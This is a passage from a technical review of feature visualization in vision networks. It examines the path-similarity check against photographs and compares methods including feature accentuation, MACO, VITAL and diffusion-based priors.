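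They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified, since these may not strongly activate the unit for their own class. From the remaining images, they used every tenth pair of photographs from the same class, every hundredth pair from different classes, and every fifth pair of a visualization and a photograph. They dropped a few layers where S_same and S_diff differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve of scores by averaging over seven neighbouring layers.

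The scores stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for cat visualizations resembled the activations for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of flowers or pizzas did. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

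They don't require a match in every layer, because a visualization could have different edges and colours from a photograph and still be a good explanation. But Olah and colleagues had described the middle and later layers of this network as responding to parts of objects and to sophisticated concepts. If the visualizations showed the parts that matter in photographs, the scores in those layers should have been well above 0, but in many of the layers they were not.

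The low scores in the middle layers are the most informative, and those in the earliest layers are less reliable. Early layers respond to edges and textures that most photographs share, so S_same and S_diff are presumably close together there. If they differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in S_vis changes the score by 0.5. The rise near the last layer is also weaker evidence than it appears that the network processes visualizations like photographs. The search made these images to activate a last-layer unit, which requires activating at least some of the units just before it.

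Differences in layout may also explain part of the result. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each channel at each position, so the correlation depends on the layout of the image as well as its content. Photographs tend to have one object near the middle with a background around it, while visualizations often repeat the same pattern across the whole frame. A channel that detects paws could respond just as strongly to both but contribute little to the correlation because it responds in different places. The rescaling accounts for differences in layout among photographs of the same class, but not for a layout that no photograph has. Later layers have coarser maps, which might account for some of the rise in the last third.

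The design also doesn't compare visualizations of one class with photographs of another, which would help in interpreting a score of 0. Visualizations differ from photographs in many ways unrelated to their class, and these differences lower S_vis. They don't affect S_diff, because both of its images are photographs. Suppose that S_diff is 0.20 as before, and that an airplane visualization has a correlation of 0.05 with photographs of cats. A cat visualization with a correlation of 0.20 would score 0, even though it was much closer to the cats than the airplane visualization was. It would contain real information about how the network recognizes cats, offset by the differences unrelated to class. The missing comparison would show whether this is happening. The claim that the network processes the two kinds of image alike would still fail, but the comparison could show that the difference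 between them is mostly unrelated to cats.

### Other measures and unfamiliar photographs

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with Pearson's correlation and with cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of activations point in the same direction. Because cosine similarity is much faster to compute, they could use every pair for the ten classes instead of a subsample. Both measures gave the same results, so the low scores don't depend on ranking the activations or on which pairs they sampled.

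*Feature Accentuation* (2024), by a second team, repeated the measurement with Pearson's correlation on 50 ImageNet classes and also found that conventional visualizations had a low correlation with photographs of their class through most of the network. Photographs altered by the paper's own method scored higher than unaltered ones. The correlations varied widely between neighbouring layers of different types, and this team also had to smooth its curves to make the trend visible. The study extends the result beyond ten classes and one group's code, but it used the same network, Inception-V1.

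An anonymous reviewer suggested a simpler explanation for the failure. Visualizations look like nothing in the training data, and a network may process all unfamiliar images in unusual ways. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea by recomputing the two baselines with photographs from other datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, and standard models are roughly 10 to 15 percent less accurate on them. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") contains only things outside ImageNet's classes and is designed to test how models handle unfamiliar input. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the network's response, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object should have produced responses with little in common. S_same would then have fallen, and the visualizations would have scored much better against the new baseline.

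That did not happen with either dataset. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from NINCO were still far more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unfamiliarity plays no part in the failure, or visualizations are much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO photographs are.

The latter seems quite possible. NINCO photographs may show unfamiliar objects, but they have the lighting, textures and composition of other photographs, which visualizations lack. A small six-layer network that Geirhos and colleagues trained for another purpose could tell visualizations from photographs with 99.49 percent accuracy. This shows that the two kinds of image hardly overlap, though it doesn't measure how far apart they are.

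The new baselines are also a mismatched control, because they compare two unfamiliar images from the same dataset, whereas S_vis compares an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. Two NINCO photographs could differ from ImageNet in the same way and so remain similar to each other. A closer control would compare an ordinary ImageNet photograph with an unfamiliar image of the same class, such as a drawing or a badly distorted photograph. NINCO has no such images because it shares no classes with ImageNet.

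Even if the visualizations fail because they are so unlike photographs, the network would still be processing them differently, so they would still be a doubtful guide to what it does with photographs. But researchers could try to fix this by keeping the search closer to natural images, as several newer methods do, without giving up on activation maximization.

### What a correlation over a whole layer can miss

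Geirhos and colleagues define a path as ending at one particular unit, but they compute their correlation over every activation in a layer, including those that don't influence that unit.

Suppose the "cat" unit depends on just 20 of the 1,000 units in a layer, and a photograph of a cat makes those 20 the most active in the layer. A visualization might activate the 20 exactly as the photograph does but put the other 980 in random order. Its Spearman correlation with the photograph would be about 0.06, even though the activations that the "cat" unit depends on are the same. Another visualization might rank the 980 as the photograph does but leave the 20 at the bottom, all inactive. Its correlation would be about 0.88.

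Real layers do contain active units that make no difference, although the division isn't so neat. Görgün and colleagues looked at a unit in the ResNet50 classifier that detects ears. In an earlier part of the network, one unit was active on the ears in a photograph and another on the background. The team applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation backward and divides it among earlier units according to their contributions. This method attributed the ear detector's activation only to the activity on the ears.

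Weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit under study could improve the check, because the background would then hardly affect the score. But the weights would come from another explanation method, which needs its own sanity checks.

Switching units off is a more direct way to find out which ones matter. Zhang and McMillan (2025) did this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a study of saliency maps. Researchers often evaluate saliency maps with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds the photograph's pixels in the map's order of importance. The sooner the network becomes confident of the original class, the higher the map's score. Zhang and McMillan wrote a program that uses gradients to search for the map with the best insertion score, much as activation maximization searches for an image. It beat every other method they compared. Even without a photograph,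 starting from an entirely black image, the program got each of six networks to predict a requested class in more than 92 percent of attempts.

They suspected that the optimized maps were reaching the right answer by a different route. To test this, they first found out which channels in a late layer each original photograph depended on. They switched off the channel whose loss reduced the probability of the class most, then the next, and continued until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and calculated

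ρ = (insertion score with the channels off) / (insertion score with the channels on)

If ρ is near 1, the score hardly depends on the channels that the network used for the photograph. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, with both VGG16 and ResNet50, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46 for the established saliency methods in the comparison and about 0.8 for the optimized maps. When Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels, ρ was about 0.995 for all methods, so the lower values depended on which channels were switched off.

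They also measured how similar the activations were to those for the original photograph, and the two measures did not always agree. RISE had somewhat less similar activations than several other methods, but its score depended on the photograph's channels at least as much as theirs did. One partly constrained version of the optimizing program looked normal on VGG16 by both measures, with a ρ of 0.42 and a cosine similarity of 0.63. It could still produce the requested class from a black image 95 percent of the time, so it falsely passed both checks, one of which is closely related to the path-similarity check.

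Switching channels off has problems too, because it can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, and because ρ depends on the layer and the stopping point. Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels in the transformer DeiT-Small, and there the test failed to separate the optimized maps from those of two ordinary methods.

Even so, the same experiment would be worth running on feature visualizations. Researchers could find the channels that photographs of cats depend on, switch them off, and see whether the visualization still activates the "cat" unit. If it did, the activation must arrive by a different route, regardless of how the responses to the visualization and the photographs correlated. Geirhos and colleagues compared activations but did not switch any units off, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about causes.

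They acknowledge this for high scores. They point out that the rising correlations in later layers do not show that the activations there came about in the same way, and, as with their X-ray, a good result on the whole check would not make a visualization trustworthy. Passing may require very little. Dataset examples, for instance, pass automatically because they are photographs, and the network processes them like any others. A picture of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to the grass.

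Low scores need similar caution. In the example with 1,000 units, the correlation could be low even if the route to the "cat" unit was identical. Something like this is unlikely to explain the results in dozens of layers at once, because a class unit in Inception-V1 depends on very many earlier units. The check cannot rule it out, but weighting the activations or switching units off could.

### Images that are meant to exaggerate

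One could also reject the premise that a network should respond to visualizations as it does to photographs. Activation maximization searches for the image that activates a unit most, so its results should be more extreme than anything in a dataset. That exaggeration can make it easier to see what the unit responds to.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that synthetic images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as natural images did. Stopping the search early, when the activation matched that of natural images, did not make the results look more like photographs. They had much less colour contrast and hardly any meaningful features. With that method, at least, a visualization has to activate a unit more strongly than natural images do before people can interpret it.

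Bladon and Bent's study of brain activity is a good test of whether an exaggerated image can still be informative, because neuroscientists already know roughly what each brain region responds to. They used TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts the activity an fMRI scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. TRIBE v2 bases its predictions on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and searched for still images that would activate each of seven regions of the visual system.

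Maximizing the predicted activity of one region tended to raise the activity of many others. Bladon and Bent therefore maximized the average predicted activity in the target region minus the average over the rest of the brain's surface, with a small penalty to discourage fine-grained noise. They ran the search five times for each region, with 3,000 steps per run and the same settings throughout.

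For the early visual areas V1 to V4, the images progressed from dense fields of small edges to larger curves, which fits what neuroscientists know about these areas. The images for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, contained eyes, noses and the outlines of jaws. The images for area MT, which responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the search could produce only still images. The images for the place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, were less clear. All five consisted of straight parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent declined to call them scenes.

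The predicted response of the face area to different images was as follows.

| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image produced about four times the response of the photograph. Bladon and Bent call it a super-stimulus and regard it as an adversarial image rather than a typical face. It still contained recognizable facial features, which correctly indicate what this region responds to. If a path-similarity check on V-JEPA 2 gave this image a low score, it would be rejecting a broadly correct visualization.

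The case is weaker than it may seem, though. The factor of four is only a rough indication, because the comparison used one photograph and one drawing. Bladon and Bent knew what each region was supposed to prefer before they judged the images, and in the figure showing all 35 results they replaced one of the face images with the clearest face they had produced. The image with the highest response was also not clearly the most face-like. When they let the search use colour, the predicted response rose slightly, to 0.343, but part of it came from a fine-grained texture laid over the face. Someone who did not already know that the region responds to faces could not have told from the response alone which part of the picture showed the region's real preference. Bladon and Bent warn that reasoning from such extremes to what a region "really encodes" risks mistaking adversarial features for real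 ones.

The study also doesn't show how a real brain responds, because all its responses are predictions. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) mentions earlier work in which images optimized on a network drove neurons in area V4 of macaques, and says that its own method can characterize and modulate fMRI responses in people. Such results make it less likely that super-stimuli are merely a quirk of the models, but they don't establish that the brain processes these images the way it processes photographs.

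Uniform exaggeration cannot explain the low scores on Inception-V1. If a visualization made every unit in a layer ten times as active as a photograph does, the ranking of the units would stay the same, and so would the Spearman correlation. Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity also ignore such a change. Visualizations and photographs must therefore differ in which units they activate as well as in how strongly.

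However, a visualization could score lower because it exaggerates the features that activate a unit and leaves out others. If optimization isolates the causes of a unit's activation, as Olah and colleagues claimed, an ideal visualization of a "bird" unit would leave out the branch that birds are often photographed on. Units that respond to branches would then be less active than they are for most photographs of birds, so a visualization that included a branch might score higher.

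Missing backgrounds seem unlikely to explain why visualizations score near 0. Photographs of birds have varied backgrounds, and S_same already reflects that variation. A bird without a background should still activate the units for beaks and feathers. Researchers could check by erasing the backgrounds of real photographs and measuring how much the similarity falls. If the edited photographs scored 0.7, for example, that would be a fairer target for visualizations than 1.

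Much of the disagreement is about what people want from a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues support their premise with statements from the literature, including the claim by Olah and colleagues that optimization can be a powerful way to understand "what a model is really looking for". Anyone who makes such claims about ordinary photographs has to explain the low scores. A proponent could make the more modest claim that a visualization shows one extreme of a unit's behavior and suggests ideas for further tests. The check doesn't count against this claim, which is close to what Geirhos and colleagues recommend. In their conference poster, they describe feature visualization as best suited to exploration and generating hypotheses, not to confirming them. They also advise looking at dataset examples alongside the visualizations, but note that even the combination may be unreliable.

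### Evidence from newer networks

Geirhos and colleagues say that the results might differ for other networks. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full check, with both photograph baselines, on a newer network. Most of the related evidence is unfavourable to the standard recipe.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closest. It measures how far a visualization departs from ImageNet photographs of the same class in a network's intermediate layers, and calls this measure plausibility. It tests a ResNetV2 and two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT. But the score is meant for comparing visualization methods with one another. The top-ranked method can still produce visualizations that are far from the photographs, which is why the path-similarity check needs its upper and lower baselines. *Sparks of Explainability* also describes each of its measures as insufficient alone.

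Görgün and colleagues used a simpler test on five networks. They visualized the last-layer units, fed the images back in, and recorded how often the network assigned them to the intended class. With the standard method, the network did so for 21 percent of images on ResNet50, 16 percent on DenseNet121, 60 percent on ConvNeXt, and 25 and 17 percent on two vision transformers. The more recent method of Fel and colleagues did better on four of the five networks, but its highest rate was only 66 percent.

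These figures are surprisingly low for images made to maximize the score of one class. The search raises that score without limiting the others, so an image can activate the "candle" unit strongly and another class's unit even more strongly. Görgün and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant features that mislead the network. In photographs that the network classifies correctly, the correct class scores highest, so on most of these networks the typical visualization differs from them even in the final layer, where one would expect the closest match.

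They also compared visualizations of five dog breeds with photographs of the same breeds, using the activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer. They plotted these with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar items are near each other. The photographs formed five separate clusters, one for each breed, while the standard visualizations formed a single group away from all of them. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot mean little, so the gap does not show how much the visualizations differed from the photographs. But the plot suggests that in this layer the five visualizations had more in common with each other than with the dogs they were supposed to represent. In Inception-V1, similarity to photographs of the right class had risen by this depth, so the pattern of low scores in early layers and higher scores in late ones may not hold for ResNet50.

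## Visualization methods that score well on the comparison

Visualizations made with the standard recipe scored near 0 on the path-similarity check through most of Inception-V1. Some other explanations score much higher, and one kind outscores photographs. Their developers used different methods to bring them closer to photographs, and a high score is weaker evidence of a good explanation if the same method could have given a poor one a high score.

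### Dataset examples

Photographs pass by definition, because the check assigns a score of 1 to the average similarity between two photographs of the same class. If a photograph of that class replaces the visualization, S_vis becomes another estimate of S_same, and the score is about 1 in every layer, regardless of the network. A program that ignored the unit and returned any correctly labeled photograph would also score about 1, much as a program that returns fresh static gets the highest score in the randomization test.

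The score is therefore not evidence that the examples are a good choice for the unit. Geirhos and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a network can manipulate this kind of explanation too. The misleading examples would still be photographs, so they would still score about 1.

### Starting from a photograph

In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues repeated the path measurement on 50 classes in order to test a method of their own. They start from a photograph instead of noise, and change it so that a unit's activation rises while the activations in an early layer stay close to what they were. The quantity they maximize is

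f(t(x)) − λ · ‖A(t(x)) − A(t(x₀))‖

Here x₀ is the photograph, x is the altered image, f is the unit's activation, and A is the list of activations in the early layer. The bars stand for the distance between two such lists, and t is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. Each step averages over 16 of these transformations.

The weight λ controls how strongly the method penalizes moving away from the photograph. When λ is zero, strange patterns spread over the whole picture, while very high values leave the photograph visibly unchanged. At values in between, the changes concentrate on the parts of the picture that matter for the unit, and an iguana gradually turns into a turtle. The useful range differed between the networks Inception-V1 and VGG11 but varied little across photographs and classes, so researchers need to find it only once for a given layer of a network.

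Hamblin and colleagues measure the distance in an early layer because comparing images pixel by pixel can be misleading. Suppose there are two plain grey pictures, one slightly lighter than the other, and a third with stripes in both shades. Pixel by pixel, the striped picture is closer to each plain one than the plain ones are to each other, since half of its pixels match exactly. But a person immediately notices the stripes, and the early layers of a network, which detect edges, also respond to them strongly. A pixel penalty therefore lets faint patterns spread through the background, while an early-layer penalty suppresses them. A late-layer penalty constrains the image too little, because very different images can produce the same late activations.

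An accentuation shows what would make the unit more active, which may be absent from the original photograph. When the team accentuated the iguana toward "school bus", one of the classes the photograph suppressed most, parts of a bus appeared in the picture. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had seen something like a bus in the iguana. To address this, the team covers the picture with a mask that reveals only the regions that were already important for the unit. The mask comes from a saliency map or the unit's own activation map, so the explanation can inherit the faults of that map.

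### Scores above those of photographs

The path measurement used 1,751 correctly classified photographs, each accentuated toward its own class at five values of λ from 0 to 10. The activations for each accentuation were then correlated with those for the photographs of its class other than its source. With a suitable λ, the accentuations correlated better with the photographs than the photographs did with one another, and the paper calls these images "supernatural". With λ at zero, the accentuations drifted toward conventional visualizations. With strong penalties, they did very well in early layers but worse in later ones.

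The method scores well partly because the search starts from a photograph, which would already score about 1 unaltered, and the penalty pulls the search back toward it. But the images made with λ at zero began from the same photographs and still drifted, so the starting point alone does not explain the result. The penalty also applied to only one early layer, so the later layers could still have diverged from those of natural images. They stayed similar while the class score rose, which is evidence in the method's favour.

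An image can correlate more strongly with photographs of cats than those photographs correlate with each other, because each photograph has features of its own, such as a sofa or an unusual pose, that lower its correlation with the others. Suppose that the activations for each photograph of a class are the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and that the individual parts are unrelated. If the shared part makes up a fraction s of the variance, then two photographs have a correlation of s, and the shared part alone has a correlation of √s with each of them. In the invented example from the previous section, s was 0.40, so an image consisting only of what cat photographs share would have a correlation of about 0.63 with them. Its score would be (0.63 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20), or about 2.2.

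A score of 1 is thus the level of an average photograph, and images can score higher. Above 1, the score measures how typical an image is, but a typical image does not necessarily explain what the unit responds to. If most cows stand on grass, grass belongs to the shared part and raises the score. Accentuation keeps the grass in a photograph of a cow whether or not the "cow" unit responds to it, because removing it would incur the penalty.

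Typicality can also conflict with this method's purpose, which is to explain why a unit responds to one particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues observe that high-scoring accentuations do not necessarily stay faithful to their starting image and can use paths that belong to other photographs of the class. That would be desirable in a general picture of the class, but it could hide why the network recognized one unusual cat.

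A harder test would be to accentuate photographs toward a different class. If a photograph of an iguana accentuated toward "turtle" produced activations like those for photographs of turtles, the starting photograph could not explain much of the similarity.

The same team ran the cascading randomization test on its method, which is rarely done for activation maximization. They accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, toward four bird classes while randomizing more and more layers of the network. At first, the photograph changed toward seemingly random targets. As more layers lost their trained weights, the penalty dominated and the photograph stopped changing at all. The method passes the test because its output clearly depends on the weights. But the output for the most heavily randomized network was the original photograph, which would score about 1 on the path-similarity check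 with a trained network.

### Accentuations in a test with people

The team also tested whether accentuations help people predict what a unit will respond to. They chose 50 units from a hidden layer of Inception-V1. For each unit, the dataset example was the piece of a photograph that activated it most. The target was the piece least like the dataset example among the 1,000 strongest activations, judging by the activations in that layer, so it activated the unit strongly but in an unusual way. Participants chose between two other pieces that resembled the target, one that activated the unit strongly and one that did not activate it at all.

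| Explanation shown | Mean accuracy | Units on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuation of the target | 58.4% | 22 |

Each group had 97 or 98 people. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuations did better than dataset examples (p = .021). That p-value seems low for a difference of 2.5 percentage points between means that each have a standard error of about 5. The standard errors probably describe the variation between units, which was large, while the test compared participants, whose averages over 50 trials vary much less. If so, the result is good evidence that people did slightly better with accentuations on these 50 units, but weak evidence that they would on another 50.

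Having participants choose between two similar images strengthens the design, since they couldn't succeed just by recognizing the general subject. However, the team deliberately picked dataset examples that were unlike the target, so they compared the two explanations where dataset examples are weakest. The method is meant for that situation, but the result shouldn't be generalized to ordinary cases.

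The experiment also does not show whether the path score is related to usefulness. The path measurement used class units and values of λ up to 10, while participants saw accentuations of hidden units with λ at 0.1. Showing participants accentuations of the same units with high and low path scores would test whether the score predicts how well participants perform.

### Fixing the strengths of the waves

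Fel and colleagues brought visualizations closer to photographs without starting from one. Their method is called MACO, for magnitude constrained optimization. They had noticed that the standard recipe, applied to a vision transformer, put far more energy into fine detail than photographs have. In the Fourier description of an image, each wave has a strength and a position, known as its magnitude and phase. People recognize objects mainly from the positions. MACO therefore fixes the strengths at their average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the positions:

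x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed list of strengths, φ is the list of positions, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The method needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

In the intermediate layers of a vision transformer, the distance between the visualizations and photographs of their class was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the standard recipe. This improvement is more informative than if the team had penalized the distance directly, because the search controlled only the strengths of the waves, and any pattern can have natural strengths. But we can't tell how close 1,097 is without the same distance for photographs.

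The activation fell, as it does with other priors. On another vision transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the average class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but also increased the distance from photographs from 618 to 707. Fel and colleagues also left every method with a learned prior out of their comparison, reasoning that these methods would "inevitably" score better on such measures. They recognized that a generator of realistic images can score better without explaining the network any better.

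Besides these scores, the MACO paper reports an experiment with 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would activate a class unit more. Those who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than those who had seen standard ones, and the standard images did not help significantly compared with no visualization.

### Matching the activations of many photographs

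VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, searches for an image that produces the same distribution of activations as a set of reference photographs, rather than one that maximizes an activation. For a class unit, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most.

The comparison uses a procedure called sort-matching. For example, a channel whose map has only four positions might have the activations 5, 1, 4 and 6 for the image under construction. The program sorts the channel's activations for each reference photograph from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists to get the targets, which might be 0, 1, 2 and 7. It assigns the highest target to the position with the highest activation, the second-highest target to the position with the second-highest activation, and so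 on. The 6 should therefore become 7, the 5 should become 2, the 4 should become 1 and the 1 should become 0. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations and their targets, here (1 + 9 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 5. The program adds up these losses over the channels of several layers and changes the image to reduce the total.

Sort-matching compares how strongly a channel is active and over how large an area, but not where in the image. This discourages the repeated patterns of conventional visualizations, because an image full of eyes would activate an eye channel in far more places than a photograph does. It also allows images with the right parts in the wrong arrangement. The team attributes the unrealistic structure in its picture of a Persian cat to the loss, and found that complicated objects such as ambulances came out poorly.

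Matching activations would also reproduce any background the reference images share. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, calculated by layer-wise relevance propagation, before matching the distributions. If the relevance scores are right, a background channel that contributes nothing to the unit doesn't affect the generated image.

Görgün and colleagues did not use these weights in their main results for class units. They matched layers before the last one, chose the references by label, and did not include the class score in the loss. On this description, the "feather" unit's own weights play no part in making its picture. VITAL would produce the same feathers if someone replaced those weights with random numbers, so it would fail the first step of a cascading randomization test. The image shows how the network typically responds to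 photographs of feathers, but it does not show which part of that response the "feather" unit uses.

The team did try relevance weights on some class units. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and the colour of the spore print remained. They describe the choice of whether to use the weights as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's exact reasoning. By that account, the main scores come from the more recognizable but less faithful version.

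### How VITAL scored

Four of the five networks assigned at least 99.8 percent of VITAL's images to the intended class, and the fifth assigned 89.6 percent. For MACO's images, the share was at most 66 percent. Görgün and colleagues also showed the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, and recorded how often it chose the right class name from 1,000 options. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on photographs that the network under study had classified correctly.

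| Network | VITAL | MACO | Standard recipe | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 63.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 58.7% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 56.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 65.8% |

CLIP played no part in making the images, so this is strong evidence that they depict their classes recognizably. On ViT-L-16 they scored higher than photographs, as accentuations did, perhaps because an image that combines what 50 photographs share can be more typical than most of them.

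The gap between VITAL and MACO may be partly due to the settings. Fel and colleagues made MACO images for a ResNetV2, and six other classifiers named the right class for 82 to 97 percent of them. In the VITAL comparison, ResNet50 recognized only 29 percent of the MACO images made for ResNet50 itself. The networks and image sizes differed, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference in recognition.

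In the main study with people, 58 participants completed three tasks. In two of them, they rated from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted a class name and how well an image for a hidden unit fitted photographs that strongly activate that unit. In the third, they described an image in their own words. VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as those from the other methods. The median similarity between the descriptions and the class name, measured with a language model, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL.

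These tasks mostly measure whether VITAL achieved its own objective. The search makes an image resemble the references for a hidden unit, and the participants then judged how closely it resembled such references. A photograph from the reference set would presumably have earned a 5. The free descriptions are better evidence because nobody told the participants what they were looking at. They show that people recognize the class, but they also fail to show that the picture contains what the unit responds to.

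A second study, with 42 people, used the task with partly covered photographs. For nine hidden units, participants chose correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the standard recipe. For four class units, VITAL reached 100 percent and the standard recipe 90 percent. This task has an advantage over the ratings because it concerns the unit's behavior, but the study covered very few units and even the weakest method did well. For class units, a participant who recognizes the class can pick the photograph that shows more of the object. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar problem with a related two-choice task, in which people can sometimes answer correctly by grouping images by subject, without being able to tell what pattern the unit detects.

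For hidden units, the team also compared how strongly each unit responded to VITAL's images and to the 50 photographs that activate it most. Averaged over 90 units, a VITAL image activated its unit more strongly than a photograph from this set about 56 percent of the time. VITAL did not optimize its images for activation, so this result supports the method independently of the matching.

Görgün and colleagues did not run the path-similarity check, although Geirhos and colleagues had recommended it for every new visualization method. VITAL would probably pass in the layers it matches, because similar distributions in every channel should mean that the same channels are active. A pass would therefore mainly confirm that the search had matched those distributions.

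### Diffusion models as priors

Several newer methods use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise step by step. Zhou and colleagues nudge the picture at each step in the direction that raises a unit's activation. They aim to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. They prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is the closest to natural images.

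The EnergyDPS method was tested on 100 features of Meta's DINOv3 vision model, after it and its competitors were tuned to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 and the competing method MACO 1.92. These ratings measure clarity, but a diffusion model can produce images of a clear concept that the feature does not represent.

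In another experiment, they kept one feature's activation roughly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7, while steering the picture increasingly strongly toward a fixed text description. The picture's content changed markedly. Images with nearly the same activation can therefore show very different things, so the choice between them has to come from something besides the unit, which in EnergyDPS is the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this model may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural.

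*DEXTER* (2025) describes a less direct method, which searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce an activating image, so the explanation is limited to what a prompt can express. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a different method to regions of the brain. It moves a numerical description of a photograph toward the descriptions of photographs that activate the region, and a diffusion model turns the result into a picture. For the region that responds to faces, the images were much more realistic than those of an earlier method but raised the predicted activity slightly less (by 0.89 against 0.98).

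None of these studies seems to have reported the path-similarity check. The check would be more informative here than for VITAL, because an image that looks like a photograph to a person need not produce the same activations as one. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) paired 793 photographs of scenes with generated images containing the same kinds of objects, and compared the activations of 64 neurons near the end of a classifier. On average, 42 neurons were less active for images generated from text alone, and 53 were less active for images generated from both the photograph and text. Moderately compressing or mildly blurring the photographs did not fully reproduce this pattern.

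This result means that diffusion images can't be assumed to pass the check just because they look realistic. It does not show that they would fail, since uniformly weaker activations would leave the correlation unchanged. Some of the study's other tests also exaggerate the difference, because Sen Sarma and colleagues selected neurons that were highly active for the photograph, and almost any second image would activate those neurons less. Comparing two photographs of similar scenes would have shown the size of this exaggeration.

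### When a method optimizes what a check measures

The original path-similarity result was informative because the standard recipe had no term for natural activations, so the visualizations were free to differ from photographs, and mostly they did. When a method includes such a term, a match is likely whether or not the image is a good explanation.

In the extreme case, a team could add the path-similarity score itself to the objective. The search could then easily score well by reproducing a photograph. Early layers preserve enough information to reconstruct an image, so an image that matched one photograph of a cat in every layer would have to be nearly identical to that photograph. It would pass perfectly, but a viewer would learn nothing new from it about the "cat" unit.

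Real methods don't go nearly this far, but the VITAL study contains two milder cases. One is an older method, DeepInversion, which raises the class score and also uses statistics of the network's activations. It did well on measures taken inside the network. ResNet50 classified all of its images correctly, and its images of dogs fell into the right clusters when Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations. But they found it hard to see a dog in those images, and CLIP, a separate model, recognized only 30 percent of DeepInversion's images overall.

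In the other case, VITAL's reference photographs were contaminated with images from outside the class. With 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy on the visualizations fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent. ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent, so the problem could not have been detected from the network's own classifications alone.

Defenders of these methods can reply that matching natural activity is a legitimate aim, so designing a method to achieve it is not cheating. An image that activates a unit by a route that photographs never use is a poor guide to how the network handles photographs, and a method that prevents this has removed a real fault. Geirhos and colleagues also hoped that their check would guide the design of better methods, so it would be unreasonable to fault a method for following that guidance.

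The reply is right, but only about the fault. A visualization has to produce natural activity and show what drives the unit, and the check measures only the activity. The bridge comparison holds for a test of the whole purpose, which this check is not. An image can produce natural activity by including everything that photographs of the class have in common.

Support for the rest has to come from measurements that the method did not optimize, such as the network's response to an edited photograph. Hamblin and colleagues used an accentuation to explain why a network had misclassified a barber shop as a truck, and concluded that it had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the truck's side. Covering the curtain in the original photograph would test this. If the "truck" score stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong, even if the accentuation's activations were natural. VITAL's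 pictures suggested that some units important for "pineapple" respond to groups of fruit. Measuring those units' responses to photographs of single pineapples and of groups of other fruit would test that explanation.

Comparing units that share the same typical photographs but respond to different things in them would also help. For example, the same photographs could activate one unit that responds to cows and another that responds to the grass under them. A method that only reproduces typical activity would give both units much the same picture, and both pictures would pass the path-similarity check. A method that identifies what causes each unit to respond would show a cow for one and grass for the other.

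## What the maximum of a function reveals about the rest of it

Two units can respond to different things and still have the same visualization, as in the cow and grass example. Geirhos and colleagues proved this is possible even for units with a very simple structure. Their theorems assume the search has found the true maximum, so a more powerful search would not solve the problem.

### Decoders and the midpoint guess

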